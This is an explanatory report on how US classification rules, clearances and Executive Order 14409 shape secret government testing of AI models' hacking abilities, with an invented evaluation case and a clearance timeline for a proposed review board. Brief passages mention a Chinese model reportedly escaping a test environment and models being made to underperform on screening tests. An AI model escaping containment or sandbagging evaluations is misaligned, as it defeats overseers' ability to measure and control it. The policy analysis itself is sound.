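# Classified Information in the Oversight of AI: Secret Testing, Cleared Members and Reports to Congress

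## Official secrecy and how it entered AI oversight

Governments that oversee advanced AI do so partly in public, through published test reports, filings and hearings, and partly in secret. The secret part, or classified track, is open only to people with security clearances. In the United States, it took its present form on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directs federal agencies to set up a secret process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. The private companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can choose not to take part under the order.

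Most American rules on official secrecy rest on executive orders, which bind the agencies that answer to the President. Congress does not vote on these orders, and a later President can withdraw them, as Donald Trump withdrew Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on the day he returned to office. The agencies that run secret tests of AI therefore belong to the executive branch, which also writes the secrecy rules.

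### Levels, clearances and compartments

The main classification rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. It sets three levels based on the harm a leak could do. An official marks information Confidential when its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret when the damage would be serious, and Top Secret when it would be "exceptionally grave". At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The technical sophistication of the information doesn't affect its level. A model's score on a hacking test might belong at any of the three levels, or at none, depending on what a hostile intelligence service could do with it.

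To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A clearance is an agency's finding that the person is eligible for material up to a stated level. Need to know is a separate decision by someone in the executive branch that the person requires the particular information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An analyst who works on foreign shipping, for example, is not entitled to read the test results of an American AI model just because she has a Top Secret clearance.

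Need to know is a more awkward condition for oversight than clearance. A reviewer can use one clearance for years, but officials decide need to know separately for each file, and they may be the ones whose work the reviewer wants to examine. Leaking is a poor alternative, because under the 2009 order it can lead to dismissal or loss of access. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) also covers the criminal laws on unauthorised disclosure.

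Intelligence agencies place further restrictions on some classified material, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges, defines it as classified material that involves or derives from particularly sensitive intelligence sources and methods. Most of it is Top Secret. Readers need a further approval on top of their clearance and can open the material only in a government-accredited room called a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), where visitors leave their phones outside. If an agency's worry about an AI model is based on an intercepted message, the company cannot learn the reason unless one of its people has the right approvals and can get to a suitable SCIF.

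The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately governs nuclear weapons data, under its own category of Restricted Data. This matters for AI because a model might reveal nuclear knowledge, and a serious test of whether it does may have to use the restricted material.

### Company secrets and unclassified government secrets

Under the 2009 order, even dangerous information can be classified only if the United States government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The weights of a commercial AI model, the learned numbers that make it work, do not ordinarily meet that condition, however capable the model is. They are a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can show a trade secret to anyone, on any terms, or publish it.

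When an agency runs its own test, however, the government produces the result, and an authorised official can classify it if disclosure would do the damage that classification requires. It is arguable whether the words "under the control of" cover a copy of a model that a company has lent to an agency. A single evaluation file can contain both the company's description of the model's design and the state's threat intelligence behind the test. The company can waive its own secrecy but cannot declassify the intelligence, and an agency that declassifies its findings may still have to keep the design confidential. Executive Order 14409 provides for both kinds of secrecy, through a classified process for measuring models and through intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms for the companies that hand them over.

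Governments also hold sensitive information that is not classified. American agencies call much of it controlled unclassified information, which is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to protect, such as personal records or details of a network's defences. People do not need a clearance to read it, but officials may share it only for a lawful government purpose. Under the 2009 order, only the words Confidential, Secret and Top Secret identify classified information, unless a statute provides otherwise, so marking a document "sensitive" does not make it classified.

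Some documents stay private only because nobody publishes them. Executive Order 14409 classifies the process for measuring models, but it neither classifies the voluntary framework through which companies submit them nor requires anyone to publish that framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials decided to show the details only to participating companies. Anyone who wants to contest secrecy has to know whether a document is classified, because a declassification request only works on classified documents.

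### The offices involved

Five offices recur throughout the American story.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial AI models and is the companies' main contact in government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks.
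- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's classified and military networks. It is part of the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War.
- The AI Security Center is the NSA's unit for the security of AI systems, and it works with CAISI on evaluations.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, runs cyber defence for most civilian federal agencies and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.
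- The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House, with a staff of a few dozen.

CAISI's changing name causes some confusion. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 NIST's page listed it as CAISSI. The federal government had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

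CAISI has also become less independent of the White House. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre. Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to them. This account comes from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information.

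### From voluntary agreements to a classified benchmark

The first American agreements for government testing of AI models had no visible connection to state secrets. On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would each give it access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes this as joint research on capabilities and safety risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later pointed out that the agreements provided for no public transparency on testing and left out some of the leading companies.

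Classified testing entered policy two months later. The Biden administration released a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, describes the memorandum's classified annex only in general terms, as covering "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

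In the published part, the White House made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian office, the lead for voluntary unclassified tests before a model's release, and told other agencies to add classified tests in their own fields. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop rapid classified testing of whether models could speed up offensive hacking. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks, and several agencies were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. Each agency was to share its results with the Institute within 30 days, as far as protections for classified and controlled information allowed. The Institute was to send the President an annual summary of the findings.

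The NSA's 120-day period ended on 21 February 2025, a month into the Trump administration. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the Institute would become CAISI. In an opinion piece written the next day, Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

Mythos, an Anthropic model that discovered flaws in existing software in spring 2026, made secrecy a prominent issue in AI oversight. Anyone who knows of a flaw before the software's maker repairs it can use it to break in, so the ability to find flaws helps both defenders and attackers. A detailed test report on such a model may also show which systems are open to attack. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks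 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and that he described its capabilities as a "step function change".

Then, in June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as covered frontier models, the category the secret measurement targets. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consulting role. Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance and promised a new classified annex within 90 days. It directs the AI Security Center to help build security partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. It does not mention the Commerce Department. In under two years, the written arrangements had reduced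 the civilian tester's role from central to marginal and expanded the NSA's.

Some in the industry, including OpenAI, argued instead that a civilian agency should handle evaluation, according to Horizon. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That describes White House policy fairly, but it is less accurate about what agencies were doing, because CAISI had continued to test models throughout.

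Officials also reduced what the public could see of CAISI's work without classifying anything. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause may not have covered foreign systems, since CAISI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

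### Who can see what

The practical case for some secrecy is that judging whether a model would really help an attacker takes knowledge from both AI companies and intelligence agencies, and neither can publish what it knows without doing some harm. The companies have the models and know how they built them and what their own testers have made them do. They do not know which weaknesses foreign intelligence services are already exploiting, or how exposed a particular military network is. The NSA and its sister agencies know more about that, but they have no commercial frontier model to test until a company gives them access.

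People outside the classified process lacked basic information about it. In July, the Congressional Research Service had to explain the June order to legislators without a definition of its central term, "covered frontier model", because the order left that definition to a later classified process. In August, a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By then, lawmakers were criticizing the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (quoted in Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The framework for submitting models was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who had access to the framework among the things outsiders did not know.

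Companies are often the source of what the public does learn. Developers publish a document with each major model, usually called a system card or model card, that describes how the model did in safety tests. Transformer looked at the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to Britain's AI Security Institute and none to CAISI. Its writer took this as a sign that the British testers are better at the work. They may be, since the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But the cards would also omit any American finding that officials had classified or had asked a company to leave out, so readers without access to classified results cannot tell whether the American testers found nothing or their findings were withheld.

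## Deciding what to classify and what to publish

An American official cannot classify a test result just because it is alarming. The White House's 2009 secrecy order sets four conditions, and the result has to meet all of them:

1. The official has the authority to classify information.
2. The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone produce it.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
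4. The official can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified, although this rule gives nobody a right to sue.

The President, the Vice President and agency heads have the authority to classify information. They can delegate it in writing, but must do so to as few officials as possible. Most people who mark documents as classified lack this authority and follow a classification guide, in which an official who has it lists what to classify, at what level and for how long. For instance, an NSA guide could make every result on a certain set of hacking tasks Secret, and testers would then mark hundreds of reports without anyone judging whether each one needed to be classified. Anyone reviewing a secret testing programme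 should therefore ask for the guide first.

The list of subjects excludes little in this field. It covers intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could describe almost any finding about a model's hacking ability. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear link to national security, so a paper on the statistics of model testing should remain unclassified. For most other findings, whether officials may classify them depends on who produced the information and what harm its release would do.

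The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. An AI company is an organisation, so officials may not classify a bad test result to save an American developer from embarrassment. If government testers let a model escape onto the internet, officials may not classify the incident to hide the mistake, but they could classify the parts that show how to repeat the escape. The ban is hard to enforce because an official who wants to hide an error can often point to a real secret in the same file.

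Officials can classify part of a document and leave the rest unclassified. They must mark which portions are classified, and when those portions are small, they should move them into a classified addendum where practicable. They must also set a date or event for declassification. If they cannot name an earlier date or event, the standard period is ten years, which they can extend to 25.

Ten years is a long time in AI. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) later found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, had hacking abilities similar to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. A secret about what the best American model can do may therefore lose most of its value within a year. An event, such as the repair of a software flaw or the replacement of a test, will often be a better end point for classification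 than a date.

### Results that belong to companies

If a company's own staff find that its new model can break into hospital networks, no official can classify that finding under the 2009 order, however dangerous it is, because it fails the second condition.

The answer changes if the company ran the test for an agency under contract, because the company then produced the information for the government. A contractor who believes such work should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The answer also changes if the company's report repeats classified intelligence that an agency shared, because whoever writes the report must carry over the classification markings.

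A company that takes part in secret testing can learn the same fact from both the classified results and its own tests. For example, the NSA may tell a developer that its model can defeat a certain defence a week after the developer's own staff found the same thing. The developer can publish its own finding but not the NSA's. It would be wise to keep dated records of in-house tests in a separate file, so that it can show later which finding it published.

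### Nuclear data and secret patents

Congress has let the government impose secrecy on private work in some areas. The Atomic Energy Act, which the Energy Department cited as its basis for Restricted Data (Federal Register, 2018), defines such data by subject. A nuclear weapon design can therefore be secret from the moment someone works it out, before any official has seen it. Lawyers sometimes call such information "born secret".

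The Energy Department can classify information as Restricted Data even if it is privately owned. Under the department's rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data, and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce in the Federal Register that it has made a determination, but it need not reveal any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. If a company's model produced part of a workable bomb design during an in-house test, the Secretary could make that output secret even though the company owned the model and paid for the test. No official has a similar power over the hospital finding.

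Patents are the other exception. The Patent Office wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it must issue a secrecy order and withhold both the application and the patent when the head of an interested agency believes that publishing an invention would be "detrimental to national security". These orders also cover private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long followed official secrecy. It counted 5,792 orders in effect at the end of September 2018. In the 2013 fiscal year, 21 of the new orders went to private inventors who had worked without government support. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought that such orders might violate the First Amendment as a prior restraint on speech, but it knew of nobody who had challenged one in court.

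Invention secrecy is unlikely to help an agency suppress a test result. The power applies to patent applications, and a score on a hacking test is not an invention. A company that protects its model as a trade secret also has no reason to file a patent application.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified test and a voluntary scheme for submitting models. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and NIST. Only clause (a) of the section's three clauses mentions classification.

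Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult others in the Defense Department as well as the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA. Neither the Treasury nor NIST is on this second list.

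It is unclear what the director determines. The words come soon after the passage on the threshold, so the most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director also decides whether each model meets it. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) goes further and says the director decides when agencies may share assessments with developers. A developer who wants to contest a decision would need to know which reading the agencies follow.

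The word "classified" does not determine the status of every document the process produces. The June order does not suspend the four conditions of the 2009 order, so an official must still connect each secret item to a harm that can be described. Clause (a) does not expressly make the threshold secret, so the agencies could publish a description of it and keep the tests classified without breaking the order.

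Clause (b) covers the voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give agencies confidential access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The White House, which has kept the framework private, declined to produce key documents after a records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

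Clause (c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. A developer can therefore refuse to submit a model, or release it over the testers' objections, without breaking the order. But clause (c) covers only section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that this happened before the classified tests could have started, and that developers know they may face legal and financial consequences for going ahead without the government's approval. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce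 in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part would have to sue under another law.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June, officials including Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Gizmodo. The instruction came as officials worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Classification law does not explain the pause, because CAISI's job is unclassified evaluation.

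Nobody has reported that an official classified the paused reports. If none did, the public lost the reports without the protections that come with classification. An official who classifies a document must be identifiable, give a reason and set an end date, and people with access to the document can challenge the decision. These rules don't apply when a superior tells an office not to publish.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the NSA's part in testing, but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", but did not ask who would decide what was possible, or on what grounds.

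Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick a sharper letter on 13 August. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna asked for answers by 1 September to four sets of questions:

- Why had two CAISI directors left, why had the centre removed documentation of its testing agreements, and why had officials blocked its reports?
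- How would the department respond to the weak safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had reportedly escaped from a test environment?
- How would it measure the risks of Chinese models with downloadable weights while CAISI had no permanent director?
- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The last question was about a topic missing from the reports that CAISI had resumed publishing. Under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and publish the results as appropriate. It published results that September, and NIST (2025) announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. Khanna cited press reports that the latest evaluations no longer covered the subject.

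CAISI's reports on Chinese models reappeared within about six weeks of the instruction. The centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, followed by a report on GLM-5.3. By December, NIST's running list also included guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

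Every model evaluation on NIST's list since June is of a Chinese model, with American models included mainly for comparison. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, found that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with an average of 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". A business choosing between suppliers can read that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop attacks, but it has no comparable government report on the safeguards of the newest American models.

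It is hard to tell how many reports the instruction stopped. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. NIST's list shows reports on only a handful of models, and the last one before the halt was about a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The public had probably never seen most of CAISI's work on American models, and the instruction made that less likely to change.

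### Should the threshold be secret?

One argument for keeping the threshold secret is that publishing it could show foreign intelligence services which capabilities worry American agencies and how well those agencies can detect them. Developers might also train a model to score just below a published threshold or to fail the tasks that count most. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* adds that detailed tests of offensive hacking could show attackers how to judge and improve their own systems.

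The roadmap argument is strong for the test questions but weak for the threshold. If officials announced only that the threshold was 60% on a secret test, attackers and developers would learn almost nothing. A description in words, such as "can break into a defended company network without human help", would tell both much more. Because the details that would help developers most would also help attackers, the agencies have to decide how precise a description they can safely publish.

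Gaming is also less of a concern while the scheme is voluntary, because a developer who wants to avoid the review can decline to submit the model instead of manipulating its score. This would change if Congress made testing compulsory. Even now, a company under pressure to take part might prefer to submit a model that scores just below the threshold than to refuse openly.

The largest companies may soon work out roughly where the secret threshold is by asking whether each new version of a model is covered. Smaller developers, with fewer models and fewer contacts in government, would learn much less. Campus Technology also warned that small companies may have trouble telling when the framework applies to them. Press reports do give them one clue, suggesting that it covers proprietary models but not open ones.

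The main objection to a secret rule is that developers cannot plan for it. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict, before a model's training run ends, whether the model will face review. The order lets developers ask about a model under development, but by then they may have spent much of the money. Customers also cannot plan around a review that might delay or restrict a product they depend on. The export directive kept Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days, by De Mooy's count.

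On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration how it would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether outside experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They thought unpredictable limits on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

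A secret threshold is also harder to correct. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch mistakes. If the threshold were too high, dangerous models would pass without review, and the public might find out only after an attack. Invention secrecy has had this weakness for decades. The government had not released its criteria for secrecy orders when the Federation reviewed the 2018 figures, so outsiders could count the orders but not judge whether officials imposed them sensibly.

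De Mooy proposes a compromise borrowed from export controls. For decades the government has published simple technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, so that companies could work out their obligations while its own assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, officials would publish a screening measure so that developers know when to expect a review. They would then use classified tests to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered.

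The public measure could be the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows in advance. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation. They can also plan a training run to finish just under the limit, or add dangerous skills after the main run at little cost. De Mooy accepts these weaknesses and treats high computation as a reason to examine a model more closely, alongside tests of what it can do.

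A public hacking test could be a second screen. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If officials set the screen at 30%, a model like Kimi K3 would go on to classified testing and one like GLM-5.2 would not. Developers could train a model for a public test or make it underperform, so officials would need to set the screen well below the level that worries them and change the test often. Some harmless models would be reviewed unnecessarily, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that developers can read. Foreign intelligence services would learn only roughly what level of hacking ability worries American officials.

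### Sorting one evaluation

An invented case shows how the rules apply to a single file. CAISI and the AI Security Center test an unreleased American model called Heron on 60 hacking tasks. Government staff wrote all the tasks, basing them on flaws that software makers have already fixed. Heron solves 41 of them, or 68%, which is above the secret threshold. During the test it also finds a new flaw in Tidegate, a program that controls pumps at water utilities, and writes a working attack. Tidegate's maker needs five weeks to fix the flaw.

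In the table, "restricted" means unclassified but shared only with people who need it, under a nondisclosure agreement or the rules for controlled unclassified information.

| Item | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the test | Public, once the company announces Heron | The date gives attackers no help and lets outsiders check how long the review took. Before the announcement, Heron's existence is a trade secret. |
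| Method | Public | Readers need to know the number of attempts, the time limit and whether safeguards were on. None of this teaches anyone to attack a network. |
| Overall score | Public, as a broad band | Customers and legislators can use it. The exact figure could help to reveal the threshold. |
| Task set | Restricted | Developers could train on published tasks and spoil the test. The flaws are old, so release would do little damage to national security. |
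| Threshold | Classified, with a public screen beside it | An official would have to explain how disclosure would help a foreign service or a developer evade detection. |
| Exploit details | Classified until utilities have installed the repair | Government testers produced a working attack on infrastructure that is still exposed. |
| Affected product | Restricted, then public with the repair | The name tells attackers where to look, but the maker and the utilities need it at once. |
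| Fix | Public as soon as it works | It protects nobody until customers install it. |

Deciding whether to publish the score is hard because exact scores can reveal the threshold. If officials announce that Heron is covered at 68% and another model is not covered at 61%, anyone can work out that the threshold lies between the two. Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal a secret that none of them reveals alone. Here it would be simpler to publish that Heron solved "more than half" of the tasks. That would also let officials follow De Mooy's advice to make the outcome of each review public and reserve classification for specific technical findings.

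If the NSA had based some tasks on foreign operations it had observed, those tasks could reveal intelligence methods and would belong in a classified addendum. The other tasks could stay restricted, since agencies can guard test material without classifying it. For example, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data.

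Tidegate's engineers have to repair the flaw, but they probably lack the clearances to see a classified exploit. The testers should write them a separate, unclassified account that identifies the faulty code and leaves out the working attack. The 2009 order encourages this by directing officials to prepare material for release at the lowest classification level possible. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the repair by comparing the old and new versions of the program. The maker should therefore warn the utilities beforehand and publish the product's name and the repair on the same day.

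If Heron's developer had found the Tidegate flaw alone in its own laboratory, the utilities would have to rely on the developer to keep the attack code private until the repair was ready.

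## Clearing board members, company staff and outside experts

After officials classify a test result, someone has to decide who outside the testing agencies may read it. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 does not provide for a board of outside reviewers. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create one, and it describes in some detail how members would gain access to classified information and how they could lose their seats.

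The bill is not law. Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it on 21 July 2026 as part of a wider AI programme. Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the programme that day. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026), lists no later step. The bill had no cosponsors at the end of August, according to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

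### The AI Risk Board

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would place the AI Risk Board within NIST. The board would work out how to test which AI capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. It would also develop best practices for companies on matters such as model cards and employees who might misuse their access.

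The Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the directors of NIST, CISA and the NSA would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would also appoint members from outside the federal government. For these outside members, the bill lists technical experts who work with AI companies, technical experts who do not, people who design model evaluations, and people with other useful knowledge. Warner presumably meant these as four separate categories, but the bill joins them with "and", which read literally would require each outside member to fit all four, including the two that contradict each other. The bill sets no share for any category, so the Secretary could appoint far more company engineers than independent academics.

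Members would serve up to three years, renewable once, and would elect their own chair for at most two years.

The Commerce Secretary must sponsor every member for a Top Secret clearance, with access to SCI "as appropriate". Within 60 days of a member's first appointment, and before the member sees anything classified, the Secretary must also decide whether to restrict the member from classified information. Security officials decide separately whether to grant the clearance. A member loses the seat if the Secretary imposes a restriction or security officials deny the clearance. The chair then nominates a replacement, from the same category if practicable, and the Board votes on the nominee.

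The Secretary's decision is the weakest part of this design. It applies to every member, including the one the NSA's director picked, and the bill sets no standard for it and requires no written reasons. A Secretary could therefore unseat a likely critic whom the security agencies had no objection to. The vote on replacements limits the damage a little, because the Secretary cannot choose who comes next.

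A clearance would not entitle members to any particular document. The bill preserves each agency's authority to deny a member "any specific pieces of classified information". It also directs the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to make sure the Board has relevant threat information. If the NSA refused to show the Board a file, members could complain to the Director but could not compel the NSA to hand it over.

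### From sponsorship to continuing checks

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. The steps below follow the eCFR rules for contractors' staff, and an agency's own appointees go through much the same process.

1. An agency or a cleared company sponsors the person for work that requires access. Companies must keep their requests to a minimum and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.
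2. The person gives fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any police record.
3. Investigators check records, mostly by computer, and hold interviews where something needs explaining. Some agencies add a polygraph test. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal investigations.
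4. An adjudicator compares the file with 13 government-wide guidelines, on subjects such as foreign influence, money and outside activities, and decides whether to grant eligibility.
5. Before the investigation ends, the agency may grant temporary eligibility if it has found nothing adverse. This normally lasts a year at most. The office that controls SCI decides for itself whether to accept it, and the person cannot appeal if the agency withdraws it.
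6. The person signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government before seeing anything. SCI requires a second agreement and a security briefing.
7. Computers then check official records for new problems for as long as the person keeps the clearance.

The last step, known as continuous vetting, has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. An AI researcher with co-authors in Beijing and relatives abroad would not automatically fail at step four, but the adjudicator would have to resolve each of these points, which takes time.

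Someone who already holds a suitable clearance can avoid most of this, because agencies generally have to accept each other's clearance decisions. Within the Defense Department, transferring a clearance takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A Secretary in a hurry would be tempted to appoint people with current clearances, many of whom come from the agencies and their contractors.

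### How many members could attend by day 120?

The latest complete government-wide figures cover January to March 2026. High-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days that quarter from first paperwork to final decision, down from 220 days two quarters earlier. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projected 146 days for April to June, against a target of 75. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

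Contractors' staff wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, made up of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. Earlier in the year, its *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) put the figure at 227 days. The earlier figure left out the slowest tenth of cases and the later one covers them all, so the increase may come partly from the change of method.

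None of these numbers is very reliable. A December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that 86% of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20%, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers. The data was from 2024, and the records may have improved since. But the Council's two reports for April to June 2026 still give different figures for DCSA's backlog, about 121,000 cases in one and more than 152,000 in the other. Both show it growing, which could slow new cases. In September, CISA, which would name at least one Board member, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

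The bill gives the Commerce Secretary 90 days from enactment to create the Board, and the Board must hold its first meeting by day 120. Suppose the Secretary appoints 12 members on day 90 and files all the paperwork the same day. Five are serving officials with Top Secret clearances and SCI access. Two of the seven outsiders have the same access from earlier government work, and the other five have never held a clearance.

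| Day after enactment | Event |
|---|---|
| 90 | The Secretary creates the Board and appoints all 12 members |
| 114 | New members get a preliminary decision, at the average of 24 days |
| 120 | Deadline for the first meeting |
| 150 | Deadline for the Secretary to decide on restricting each member |
| 165 | New members get full clearances, if the government meets its 75-day target |
| 236 | New members get full clearances, at the projected average of 146 days |
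| 333 | New members get full clearances, at the contractors' average of 243 days |

At these speeds, none of the five new members would have a full clearance by the first meeting. For an average case to finish by day 120, the paperwork would have to start 26 days before the bill became law. The preliminary decision on day 114 only allows someone to start work. A new member would need temporary eligibility to hear classified information on day 120, and could hear SCI only if the office controlling it agreed.

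The other seven could attend a classified session on day 120, but only if the Secretary had already decided not to restrict them. A Secretary who used the full 60 days could keep all 12 members out until day 150.

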